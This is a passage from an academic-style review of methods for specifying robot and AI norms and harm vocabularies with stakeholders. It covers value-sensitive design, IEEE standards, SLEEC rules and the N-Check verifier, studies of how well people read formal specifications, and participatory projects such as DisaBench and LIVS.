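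*Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which deals with monitoring factory workers, also draws on IEEE 7000. It uses the standard's ranking criteria as a basis for handling conflicts between values. In its example, a worker wants to be able to withdraw consent to monitoring, while a manager wants to hold employees accountable for accidents. The researchers wrote the worker's and the manager's statements themselves. Friedman and colleagues had warned that invented characters like these tend towards stereotypes.

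*HM-Req* (2026), which deals with the same kind of monitoring, adds a score for how strongly two stakeholders' values are likely to conflict. The score helps people decide which conflicts to discuss first, and its designers warn against using it to resolve conflicts automatically. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) goes further and turns values into formal rules that software can check for conflicts.

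### IEEE 7007 and its ready-made ontology

The IEEE 7007-2021 standard is an ontology for robots that are meant to behave ethically, and IEEE (2021) suggests using it as a guideline or a reference taxonomy. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes its five parts. One holds basic concepts such as "event" and "plan", and the others cover norms, data privacy, transparency, and violations of norms. Formal axioms restrict what each term can mean.

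With this vocabulary, an engineer could record that the dressing robot violated a norm, who or what detected the violation, and who is responsible and on what grounds. To record what the robot did to the patient, the engineer would have to add terms, because the standard contains no specific norms. In one example, a robot that advises rescue teams during floods must not recommend moving people into an unsafe area. The robot's designers have to add that norm and define "unsafe".

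The standard is still not neutral on some questions. Its axioms rule out holding a robot responsible for a violation when it acts alone, on the grounds that it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Many people would agree, but anyone who adopts the vocabulary also accepts this position.

The working group drew on academic papers, laws and international guidelines, and Houghtaling and colleagues call the outcome a consensus among a diverse community of stakeholders. They describe no requirement for users of the standard to consult anyone, so whoever extends the ontology for a care home chooses the terms for touching. They expected validation to improve as people built applications with the ontology, but published applications still seem scarce.

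### Lists, universal values and control

Friedman and colleagues offer designers a table of thirteen values, which includes privacy, trust and courtesy but not dignity. A team that worked through the table in a care home might put the patient's complaint under informed consent or courtesy and end up with different terms. Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued more generally in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009) that a list drawn up before fieldwork steers researchers towards the values on it. They wanted researchers to do fieldwork first and discover values there.

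Friedman and colleagues' paper already contains part of the reply. It presents the table as a set of prompts, says that the table is incomplete, and allows designers to start from a setting instead of a value. The two sides do disagree about whether interviewers should define their topic in advance. The paper advises them to do so because people have many concepts that they can't describe when asked directly.

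Spiekermann and Winkler offer some evidence for the critics. Students in Vienna studied a system for tracking the location of older customers in a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list of values that included privacy, named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group, which had read no list but had talked to customers in the shop, found that helpfulness mattered most. Only the second group visited the shop, so the visit may explain the result as much as the list does.

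Value Leads are supposed to keep existing lists of values from influencing a project, but IEEE 7000 includes an annex of typical ethical values, and *HM-Req* takes stakeholders' values from a psychologist's list of 56. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) repeats the complaint that fixed ontologies and ready-made taxonomies oversimplify ethical concerns and take values out of context. A formal specification eventually needs a fixed list, so for safety work the objection applies mainly to fixing the list too early.

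Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next steps for value sensitive design*, argued that the approach claimed too much. This was partly self-criticism, since Borning had co-written the earlier paper with Friedman and Kahn. They wanted its supporters to soften their position on universal values, put lists of values in context, include more of what participants said, and make it clearer where the researchers were speaking.

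Friedman and colleagues originally claimed that only some values are universal, and that people recognise these everywhere in the abstract but differ over them in practice. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, keep some things private without separate rooms. Van de Poel observes that other critics have made what looks like the opposite complaint, that the approach lacks any moral foundation. He thinks designers have to work amid moral disagreement and shouldn't commit to one theory. This dispute matters little for a harm vocabulary. Even if everyone values dignity, they can still disagree about whether the robot's log needs HoldPerson or GarmentRemoved, and people differ most at this concrete level.

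The complaint about participants' voices is stronger. When researchers write both the worker's and the manager's statements, nobody can tell whether a worker would have put it that way or raised a different issue.

Sasha Costanza-Chock makes the most serious objection in *Design Justice* (2020), arguing that value-sensitive design leaves the professional designer's position unquestioned and doesn't call for affected communities to take part in design, let alone control it. This is narrower than the general charge that consultation doesn't change who holds power, because it concerns what the method requires of its practitioners.

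Friedman and colleagues' paper partly supports this. It notes that low-level employees may have no control over a system, whether or not they use it, and refers readers to participatory design, a separate tradition, for ways to equalise power. *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design* instead proposes changing the method itself by adding structured deliberation and boundary critique, which means questioning whom and what an analysis leaves out. Either remedy would need people who can attend. *REConnect* (2025) points out that existing value-based methods assume an organisation with identifiable stakeholders who can keep appointments, but a care home's patients may be too ill or confused to do so.

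Designers can therefore combine value-sensitive design with shared control, but the method doesn't require it. A manufacturer could interview every patient, derive HoldPerson from what they said, and then leave it out because asking permission slows the robot down. The patients would have no right under the method to restore it.

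## Rules written by stakeholders in a formal language

Researchers, mainly at the universities of York and Toronto, have tried to involve non-engineers more directly in writing the specification. In their method, lawyers, ethicists, psychologists and, at least in principle, users write rules in a language that verification software can read. The researchers call these SLEEC rules because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. The dressing robot's rule about open curtains is one example.

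A patient who doesn't want a robot to hold her without asking could help write a rule forbidding it, rather than only describe her values to an interviewer. Software could then check every later design against that rule. For this to work, the formal language must have a word for holding someone, and she must be able to tell whether the finished rule means what she intended.

### The five stages

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into five stages. Its example is ALMI, a prototype home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps its user cook pasta and calls for help after a fall or a fire.

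The developers first list the robot's capabilities, meaning what it can perceive or do that bears on people's norms. Each capability becomes an event or a measure, so the list supplies the signature for all the rules. Prospective users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define ALMI's two tasks, but several of the symbols with ethical content came from other sources. The symbol userOccupied, which is true when the user is doing something the robot shouldn't interrupt, came from later research on the robot's norms. The symbol humanAssents, which is true when the user agrees to a call for help, came from existing ethical and legal frameworks.

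In the second stage, a group that should include ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, regulators, developers and users writes the rules. They pick the principles that matter for this robot, such as autonomy, and find a concrete proxy for each one. Asking for the user's assent is a proxy for autonomy. The group then matches the proxy to one of the robot's capabilities, here humanAssents, and writes a rule with it. This is similar to van de Poel's method of deriving requirements from values, except that the group has to use something the robot can already sense or do, or else ask for a new capability.

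In the third stage, software checks the rules for faults, and the group repairs them. In the fourth, engineers tie each symbol to a sensor reading or an action and include examples of obeyed and broken rules in the training data. They also add guardrails, which are programs that monitor the robot and block forbidden actions.

The fifth stage checks a model of the robot's design against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a team that has accidentally designed ALMI to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The verifier returns a trace in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes five minutes to call for help. The rule allows at most four minutes, so the team has to change the design. A robot that can't pass all five stages, even after repeated attempts, should not go into use.

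### A fall and a fire

A rule names a trigger after "when" and a response after "then", usually with a time limit after "within". The trigger can include a condition on the measures. An exception after "unless" can have its own response. A rule can have several exceptions, and the last one that holds takes effect. If that exception has no response, the robot has no duty under the rule.

Two of ALMI's rules concern emergencies. R2 is `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`. R3 begins with `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes` and adds an exception to respect the user's autonomy, `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`.

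Each rule looks reasonable on its own, but the rules can conflict. If the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, R3 forbids any call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm then goes off at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, so the robot will have to break one of the two rules.

The same happens with any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall. An alarm at minute t requires a call between t and t + 2, which is entirely within the four-minute bar if t is 2 or less. If the alarm comes later, the robot can obey both rules by waiting for the bar to end, although few people would want it to wait during a fire.

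Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the bar to one minute. The robot in the example may then call at any time between minutes 1 and 3. If the alarm comes after the fall, the robot always has time to call once the bar ends, because R2 allows two minutes. A smaller conflict remains if the alarm comes first. R2 permits the robot to wait 90 seconds after the alarm without calling. If the user then falls and refuses help, the robot is barred from calling for a minute but must call within 30 seconds. A robot that calls as soon as it detects smoke avoids this conflict, but the rules don't require it to call that soon.

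The repair also shortens the time for which a refusal counts. If a user has fallen and wants nobody called, the robot must now respect that for one minute instead of four. She might have preferred to keep the four minutes and allow an earlier call only if a fire breaks out. That is difficult to write as an exception to R3, at least under Feng and colleagues' semantics for the language, because the robot tests exceptions when the trigger occurs, which in this case is before there is any smoke. Calinescu and colleagues do describe a priority for smoke alarms, but they put it in the guardrail and not in the rule, so someone who read only the rules wouldn't know about it.

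R3 had a worse fault in its vocabulary. An unconscious person can't assent, so humanAssents is false for her, as it is for a person who says no. The original rule therefore forbade the robot to call for help for the people who needed it most. No new time limit could fix this, because the signature had no symbol to distinguish the two cases. Calinescu and colleagues added a measure, userResponsive, and limited the prohibition to users who respond but do not assent. The robot then needed a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

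### What the software can check

The checking tool that Feng and colleagues built, N-Check, treats a set of rules as a set of permitted traces. Let R be the rules and L(R) all the traces that obey every one of them. The tool looks for five kinds of fault:

- A rule is redundant if deleting it would add no traces to L(R).
- A rule is in vacuous conflict with the others if its trigger occurs, with its condition true, in no trace in L(R), because setting it off always leads to a violation.
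- A rule is in situational conflict if some history breaks no rule up to the moment of the trigger, but every way of continuing it does. The fall and the fire are an example.
- The rules are too restrictive if somebody describes a behaviour the robot needs, and no trace in L(R) contains it.
- The rules are insufficient if somebody describes a behaviour they fear, and some trace in L(R) contains it.

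N-Check translates these questions into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that either finds a trace that satisfies a formula or proves that none exists. N-Check shows stakeholders any trace the solver finds. If the solver proves that there is none, N-Check works backwards through the proof and highlights the clauses responsible.

Feng and colleagues tried this on nine systems, among them ALMI, the dressing robot, a drone that looks for tree diseases and a system that directs patients in an emergency department. The stakeholders wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before the tool checked them, which took less than a minute per system. Feng and colleagues report 62 faults, although their results for the individual systems add up to 68: 38 cases of insufficiency, 20 situational conflicts, eight redundant rules and two cases of overly restrictive rules.

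The situational conflicts are the best argument for the tool. Each involved only two or three rules and arose only under particular conditions, so careful readers had missed them. People of any profession who write rules for a robot would welcome this help.

### Eight authors, none of them patients

Eight people wrote the 233 rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. All eight are co-authors of the study. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the tool's developers, which reduces one source of bias. But they describe none of the eight as a patient, a carer or anyone else the systems would affect.

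The difference matters where the rules depend on a judgement about other people's lives. When the tool reported that the rules permitted some feared behaviour, such as letting patients disconnect the sensors that track their health, the authors had to decide whether it was bad. Patients might have had strong views on that, but the study mentions none who took part.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) extended the method under the name RAINCOAT. Two pairs of experts, a philosopher with a psychologist and a lawyer with a doctor, wrote rules for a lung-disease app and for a robot that helps people with dementia. The study shares the previous one's limitation that the participants were co-authors. For the dementia robot, the pair who followed the method's guidance but had no checking software wrote 57 rules, with 24 conflicts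 and 12 redundancies. The pair who used the full method wrote 26 rules and removed every conflict. Because there was only one pair per condition, the difference may be due as much to the people as to the method. Still, the result suggests that asking experts to be thorough produces more contradictions than they can find by hand.

The published evidence for SLEEC rules concerns stakeholders in the wide sense. The method allows affected people to take part, and Calinescu and colleagues list users among those who should. But the tests show what a small group of academics can do with the language after working on it for some time. Feng and colleagues report that the work on the nine systems took around 140 hours.

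### How a missing word gets in

The process begins with a list of the robot's capabilities, so the people who write the rules start from a vocabulary that its developers have largely chosen. If the dressing robot's list has no HoldPerson, a patient at the second stage can't map a complaint about being held to any capability.

Calinescu and colleagues let the group go back to the first stage to add a capability that a rule needs, or to remove one that causes trouble, such as a camera in a bedroom. In RAINCOAT, participants can recommend a capability if they think people might be harmed without it. Feng and colleagues give the example of RemoveData, which lets patients have their records deleted from the robot that assesses them in an emergency department.

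In the N-Check results, stakeholders added 52 rules and 15 events or measures while repairing faults. The nine systems had more than 500 events and measures between them, so the vocabulary grew by about 3%. The driver-monitoring system gained five symbols, the dressing robot gained one, and two systems gained none. Feng and colleagues don't record who proposed each new symbol.

The software can't suggest a missing symbol, but a trace may prompt a person to think of one. Anyone who sees the robot ignore a motionless user on the floor, and knows that unconscious people don't answer questions, can tell that a symbol like userResponsive is missing. This works only when the trace shows something wrong. It wouldn't work for the patient the robot gripped on Tuesday, because her trace looks exactly like Monday's.

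Adding a symbol also costs money, because somebody has to build the sensor or write the detection software. Earlier proofs may no longer hold either. If the developers can't afford a capability that the rules need, Calinescu and colleagues say the project should stop. They would also accept cancellation when stakeholders can't agree on the rules, and they regard this as a good outcome because it keeps a robot that might violate people's norms out of use. In principle, this gives stakeholders more power than anything in value-sensitive design, because a single patient who refuses to agree could block the project. But Calinescu and colleagues don't say who has the authority to stop it, so a manufacturer could decide instead that the patient was outvoted.

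### Whether people can read the rules

A rule written on a patient's behalf protects her only if someone can tell when it is wrong. SLEEC's developers describe the language as accessible to people without a technical background, and it is easier to read than most logical notation. But its resemblance to English also has a drawback.

The difficulty in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) is how to interpret the word "unless". When people are told that a robot will open the curtains unless the user is undressed, they tend to conclude that it will leave them closed if she is undressed. Strictly speaking, the sentence covers only the case in which she is dressed. Troquard and colleagues show this with the example of a woman called Ana, who attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. Adding that she may still attend remotely from Rome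 does not contradict the first statement, so the first statement did not rule out her attending from there.

The original dressing rule can be misread in the same way. A reader who takes `unless curtainsOpen` as ordinary English will think it forbids the robot to dress a patient with the curtains open, which it doesn't. Writers can prevent this misreading by giving every exception its own response. Troquard and colleagues make an argument about language, but give no data on how many people misread such rules.

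Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested another formal language, signal temporal logic, which engineers use to constrain how a robot moves over time. Their 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a simplified game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's robots. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plans that met it would lose.

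On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. Half were valid, so approving every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose.

Siu and colleagues showed people some specifications as formulas, some in English with indented lines, and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English but did no better with it. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers also looked at 25 papers that presented formal specifications as interpretable, and found that none had tested this on anyone except its authors.

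*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to an earlier paper with the same short title, tested whether active learning would help people. Active learning is a standard teaching technique in which learners work through problems themselves. Average accuracy was 65%, and people who had active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than people who had none.

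Writing formulas seems to be harder than reading them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They ran three rounds of surveys with students on a logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and one with 29 researchers who had met the logic before. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and from the second round they also judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Researchers and students made similar mistakes, most often when turning English into a formula, which is what stakeholders have to do to write a rule.

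When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about traces, they found that these participants did better than those in their own study but also had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. The tendency to approve therefore appears in two languages and among people with training, which makes it the most worrying result for SLEEC. When developers ask a patient or an ethicist to sign off a set of rules, they put that person in a position where people tend to say yes.

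These studies probably overstate how hard it is to understand a single SLEEC rule. The specifications in the capture-the-flag test contained between 17 and 49 symbols, and participants had to think about every possible plan. A patient who reads `when ReachForPerson then not HoldPerson within 1 minute unless personAgreed` has much less to keep in mind. But the faults in ALMI's rules came from combinations of rules and from cases that nobody had pictured, and finding such faults is much the same task as in the game. A reader can easily understand each of the dressing robot's 31 rules and still find it hard to see what they permit together.

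### Language models as interpreters

Language models can write fluent explanations of formal text, so researchers have begun to use them as intermediaries between stakeholders and formal specifications. This role will matter more if AI agents take over proving, as Ammann expects, and leave people to judge the specifications.

When SLEEC rules conflict, one of the standard checkers prints only a list of events, measurements and clock ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that gives a language model this list, the rules and a description of the system. The model explains the scenario in ordinary language, names the rules involved and suggests two repairs.

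Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the model on rule sets with deliberate faults. Each group had 25 minutes to work on one system with the model and 25 minutes to work on another without it. Both groups fixed all four faults with the model, and one group did so in half the time. Without the model, each group had fixed two faults when time ran out.

This result is promising but preliminary, since it comes from only two groups. It measures whether people can remove conflicts, not whether they understand the rules. A group could accept the suggested repair and see the conflict disappear without noticing what the new rule allows. Shortening the bar on emergency calls also removed a conflict, but a user who wanted her refusal respected might still object to the change.

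RAINCOAT uses a language model earlier, to find links between symbols. The checker doesn't take into account what symbols mean, so it finds no conflict between a rule that mutes notifications when the battery is low and another that sends the user a warning when the battery is low. A person would spot the conflict immediately, and GPT-4 also found it. Across the nine systems from the N-Check study, the model proposed 103 such links. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist accepted 53 of them by majority vote, and these exposed 13 new faults in the rules. Current models would probably propose fewer bad links, but someone would still have to notice the bad ones, and the tendency to approve would apply to a model's suggestions as much as to a formula.

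In Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user judges examples instead of reading rules. The program keeps a large collection of formulas that fit the user's answers so far. It picks two formulas, one that allows a certain sequence of events and one that forbids it, asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable, and discards every formula that the answer contradicts. The user can also give hints in ordinary language.

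In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. One of the program's questions is whether the robot may pick up twice and then deliver once. The user rejects this, which rules out formulas that require only a delivery at some later time. The program finds the right formula after 16 such questions, or 20 if the user gives no hint. In tests on 36 target formulas, it found every one when it compared all remaining candidates, and on average needed fewer than seven questions beyond an initial ten examples.

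A simulated user answered the questions in those tests. It gave some wrong hints but always judged the examples correctly. Real people would sometimes misjudge them, although judging one example at a time is easier than the task that so many of the capture-the-flag participants failed. The greater limitation is that the examples consist of symbols somebody chose beforehand. The program could never ask the patient about an unwanted grip, because none of those symbols represents one.

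If a stakeholder judged real mornings instead of traces, she might accept Monday's and reject Tuesday's, even though the two have identical traces. No formula can fit both answers. Treating this as a user error would discard her complaint, whereas asking her what was different about Tuesday might show that the program needs a new symbol.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tests whether affected people can check SLEEC rules written on their behalf. A trial could test this with care-home residents and carers who had no part in developing the method. They would describe in their own words how the dressing robot should behave, and specialists would turn their descriptions into rules. The researchers would then plant a fault in half of the rule sets, such as an exception with no response, a time limit of ten minutes where residents had asked for two, or a ban on calling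 for help when a person is unconscious.

The researchers would randomly assign participants to read the rules, read a language model's explanation of them, or judge example mornings. Participants would then accept or reject each rule set. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because people who approve everything get all the sound rule sets right. The researchers should compare how often participants reject faulty rules with how often they reject sound ones. If the two rates are about the same in all three groups, the residents' approval is very weak evidence that the rules are sound, and they are relying on the specialists who did the translating. If one group rejects the faulty rules much more often, developers would know how to present rules to the people they affect.

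A set of rules cannot show which words the formal language lacks, so finding them requires a separate test. Participants could watch films of the robot at work, including one in which it grips a patient without asking, and say whether anything they saw should be forbidden. The researchers would count how many objections the existing symbols could express, and how many of the rest led the developers to add a new symbol.

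## Building the harm vocabulary together with affected groups

People who write SLEEC rules start from a list of capabilities drawn up mostly by the robot's developers. In participatory ontology engineering, the people who will use a vocabulary or be affected by it help decide which terms it includes and what each one means. The methods come from fields such as biology, where laboratories need shared terms for their data. Researchers have only recently begun to build lists of AI harms in a similar way.

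### Questions first, then a draft

The work often begins with competency questions, which Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox introduced in the 1990s. These are questions that the finished ontology must be able to answer, and people can write them in ordinary language before anyone has chosen a symbol. Residents of a care home with a dressing robot might ask:

- How often last month did the robot hold someone who had not agreed to it?
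- Whom did it undress while another person could see?

Engineers then try to write each question in the ontology's symbols and compute an answer from the robot's records. With only DressingRequest, DressingStarted and curtainsOpen, they can't write either question, which shows that the ontology is missing terms. N-Check couldn't have detected this, but the method works only if someone thinks of a question that needs the missing terms.

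To produce a draft, engineers collect candidate terms from documents and conversations, define each one, place it under a broader term and add logical rules. For example, the term HoldPerson might go under "physical contact", with a rule that every instance of HoldPerson involves exactly one person.

DILIGENT, a method that Sofia Pinto, Steffen Staab and Christoph Tempich published in 2004, covers what happens next. It suits people who work in different places and answer to different managers. It has five steps:

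1. **Build.** A small group of engineers, domain experts and users writes a first version, which need not be complete.
2. **Local adaptation.** Each site takes a copy and changes it to suit its own work, but can't alter the shared version.
3. **Analysis.** A board collects the sites' changes and their reasons, and looks for needs that several sites have in common.
4. **Revision.** The board decides which changes to adopt and issues a new shared version.
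5. **Local update.** Each site decides how much of the new version to take over, and the cycle starts again.

Participants record their arguments in a fixed form. Someone raises an issue, others propose ideas for settling it, and each argument counts for or against an idea. For example, a care home might raise the issue that the shared ontology has no term for the robot holding a patient, and propose HoldPerson. The manufacturer might object that this would also count the times the robot steadied someone who was falling. A nurse might suggest a further measure, personFalling, to separate the two cases. Anyone can later look up the exchange to see why the ontology contains personFalling.

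Under DILIGENT, a home could start counting HoldPerson in its own copy within days. The board decides whether the term enters the version that the manufacturer tests against, so it matters a great deal whether any patients sit on the board.

### Creating agreement that did not exist before

Neuhaus and Hastings (2022), in *Ontology Development is Consensus Creation, Not (Merely) Representation*, argue that a community usually has no shared view for ontology developers to collect. People discover that they disagree only when they have to agree on a definition, and most of the work is bringing them to an agreement that did not exist before.

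Their main example is the word "cell", which even biologists define differently. A dictionary definition requires a nucleus, which bacteria don't have. The Gene Ontology's old definition includes the cell wall. The Cell Ontology's definition also covers cells that scientists have taken out of an organism. One of the two authors helped write a fourth definition, for an anatomy ontology. Writing it took a group of experts several hours, and some still thought the result was an unsatisfactory compromise.

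They explain this by distinguishing statements in an ontology that fix what a term means from those that use the term to say something about the world. "HoldPerson occurs when the gripper closes on any part of a person's body" is a definition, while "the robot held 40 people without asking" is a claim that evidence can show to be false. Evidence can't settle the definition because it is a choice, so people have to agree on it if they want to use the same word.

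Neuhaus and Hastings recommend several techniques for reaching agreement. Experts explain their work to an ontologist who knows nothing about it, which forces them to spell out what they usually take for granted. The ontologist draws the diagram, because people are more willing to correct an outsider's mistakes than a colleague's. When a word causes trouble, the group drops it for a while and calls the candidate meanings x1, x2 and x3. The three care homes could do this with "rough handling". If x1 is a grip without agreement and x2 is contact above a certain force, they might find that they had always used the term to mean x2 and that they need both concepts.

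The evidence for this thesis is the experience of two people who have built many ontologies, and the cell example makes it convincing for science. The thesis applies less well to harm. Biologists who argue about cells all gain from a shared definition because they want to combine their data, but a manufacturer may gain from having no word for unasked handling, and good mediation won't necessarily change that.

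### What a language model can do

OntoChat, a tool from 2024, uses a language model for the early stages of ontology design. The model prompts users to describe who they are and what they need, helps them write this as a short story, and extracts competency questions from it. It groups similar questions and can later help test whether a draft ontology answers them. A resident who would never write a competency question might be willing to describe her morning to a chatbot. But the model might put "it holds me" and "it is rough" into one group, and she might approve the result because it reads well.

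Neuhaus and Hastings doubted that software could resolve differences between experts, but they were writing about the tools of 2022. Current models can summarise opposing positions and draft a compromise definition. Their other argument doesn't depend on how good the software is. They imagine an AI that predicts election results perfectly, and point out that nobody would accept its prediction in place of a vote. People accept losing an election partly because they had a say in it. Similarly, a model might produce exactly the list of harms that residents would have agreed on, but they would have no reason to regard it as theirs.

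### DisaBench: twelve harms and a veto

The clearest recent attempt to build a harm vocabulary with an affected group is Microsoft's *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), which aims to find harms to disabled people that general safety tests miss. In one of its examples, a chatbot tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done.

The researchers began by testing several models hands-on and holding five online workshops with over 100 disabled people, recruited through a disability employee network. Each workshop lasted an hour and averaged more than 20 people, which left less than three minutes per person. Participants described failures they had encountered and four ways of phrasing a request that tended to trigger them, such as writing as an employer.

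Five working sessions then turned this material into twelve categories under five headings:

- **Harmful advice:** physical harm, loss of social or economic opportunities, and advice that attacks identity, such as telling people to mask a disability.
- **Representational harms:** dehumanisation, stereotyping and mocking, erasure, worse service once a user mentions a disability, and pity or glorification.
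- **Behaviour reinforcement:** feeding harmful patterns linked to neurodiversity and learning, or to mental health.
- **Denial of human rights.**
- **Digital strain:** output that overloads people who process information differently.

A category was included only if the team could observe it in what models wrote and disabled contributors recognised it as meaningful. Kim and colleagues describe the second requirement as an effective veto, since a category that the contributors rejected stayed out however easy it was to measure. This is more power than value-sensitive design gives anyone. But the contributors had no matching right to add a harm they cared about if the testers couldn't observe it in a model's answers. Kim and colleagues also don't say how many people held the veto, or whether they came from the workshops.

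The team wrote 175 prompts, 81 innocent questions and 94 designed to provoke harm, and gave each to three models. Four annotators with lived experience of disability divided up the 525 responses, with two annotators labelling each one as harmful or safe.

The usual measure of agreement between two such people is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is how often they agree and c is how often they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average κ here was 0.31, but it was 0.18 for erasure and only 0.09 for pity.

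Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that disabled people disagree about pity, not that the guidelines were at fault, because the same guidelines produced much better agreement on physical harm. That doesn't quite follow, since guidelines that are clear about physical harm can still be vague about pity. The figure for pity also rests on only 33 responses, but it is still good evidence that naming a category "pity" doesn't make people agree on what belongs in it.

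### Who decides what counts as pity

The two annotators disagreed about 143 responses, 27% of the total. A fifth rater settled all of these, judging 57 harmful and 86 safe. This rater had expertise in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, but no lived experience of disability.

These decisions had a large effect on the result. The annotators had agreed that about 67 responses were harmful, so the fifth rater added nearly half of the final 124. Each of the 86 responses recorded as safe had been called harmful by an annotator with experience of disability. Kim and colleagues report that the fifth rater flagged fewer of the subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category, and they suggest using several adjudicators in future.

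A group can therefore control the categories without controlling how they are applied. Disabled contributors could decide that "pity" belonged on the list, but in disputed cases somebody else decided what counted as pity. Similarly, patients might get both HoldPerson and personAgreed into the dressing robot's vocabulary, but an engineer could then program the robot to set personAgreed to true whenever a patient leans towards it. The log would use the terms the patients wanted but would record hardly any grips as unasked.

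The raters included all three authors, who work for Microsoft, and one of the tested models was Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4 had the lowest rate of harmful responses, at 16%, compared with 23% for Grok-3 and 32% for Llama 4 Maverick. The raters didn't know which model had written each response, and the authors call the ranking illustrative.

The study's best result is that the categories disabled people helped to choose clearly cover harms that general filters miss. Two automatic filters, one of them OpenAI's, caught only 1% and 2% of the responses that the raters had judged harmful. About 14% of the answers to innocent questions were harmful, so users had not gone looking for all of these harms. The study didn't compare the categories with a list that disability experts had written without workshops, so it can't show how much the workshops added.

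### LIVS: from 634 concepts to one preference

*LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a project in Montreal, shows what can happen to a vocabulary after a community has agreed on it. The researchers wanted an image generator that would draw public spaces in ways that residents found inclusive. The project concerns good design rather than harm, but the steps are the same. The researchers contacted 100 community organisations, and 30 took part over two years, including groups for disabled people, older people and migrants.

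In six workshops, 28 residents compared photographs of local places and came up with 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. The team and the residents merged these into 35 criteria and then, after a vote and 34 interviews, into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen people then compared pairs of generated images, moving a slider towards the image that did better on each criterion. The published data set contains 37,710 comparisons, of which the team used 35,510 to train the model.

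Each stage lost some of the detail in the residents' concepts. Reducing the concepts to six criteria made multilingual signs part of the definition of inclusivity, so nobody could rate an image on its signs alone. The trained model drew clearer paths and more seating but didn't reliably draw ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. These may simply be hard for image generators to draw, but the training data also didn't record them separately.

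The training method needed a single winner for each pair of images, so the team took a majority vote across the criteria in a single resident's ratings, rather than across residents. If she preferred the left image for safety and comfort and the right one for inclusivity, the left image won. The result did not record her preference on inclusivity or how far she had moved each slider.

Chance also affected which preferences the model learned. Residents in a pilot had found six criteria tiring, so the platform showed three at random. Suppose someone prefers the left image on three of the six criteria and the right image on the other three. The left image would win in ten of the 20 possible draws, so the preference the model learned for this person would depend on the draw.

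The team also left neutral ratings out of the training. Many of these were for inclusivity, which residents found hard to judge from a picture. As a result, inclusivity, the criterion closest to the project's purpose, influenced the model less than comfort did.

When residents compared the trained model's images with the original model's, they preferred the trained model's 700 times and the original's 300 times, and gave a neutral answer about 1,100 times. A later thesis, *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), argues that a city should treat so many neutral answers as a reason for more discussion, not as a gap for an algorithm to fill. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) uses the project to illustrate "ontological flattening", the reduction of contested meanings to fixed technical categories, and suggests training on each criterion separately and keeping the neutral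 answers. The project published its data by criterion, so this would be possible. It would recover the information lost by taking a majority vote and dropping neutral ratings, but not the distinctions lost when 634 concepts were reduced to six criteria.

The workshops may have created the agreement among participants. Most participants leaned towards the trained model, but two who had joined late and missed the workshops showed no clear preference. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that taking part had shaped how the others saw the images. Two people are too few to prove this, but if it is true, a workshop's vocabulary may not represent residents who weren't there.

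### A volunteer taxonomy and a planned one

AIAAIC, an independent organisation that keeps a public record of AI incidents, recruited members more openly. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how more than 25 volunteers answered an open call in 2023, met at least every two weeks and decided by rough consensus. Their taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

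Two of the taxonomy's 69 harms are loss of autonomy and loss of dignity, and either would cover what the robot did to the patient on Tuesday. The taxonomy allows an incident to have several harms, so people can record both, whereas the OBO Foundry's rule against overlap would require them to choose one.

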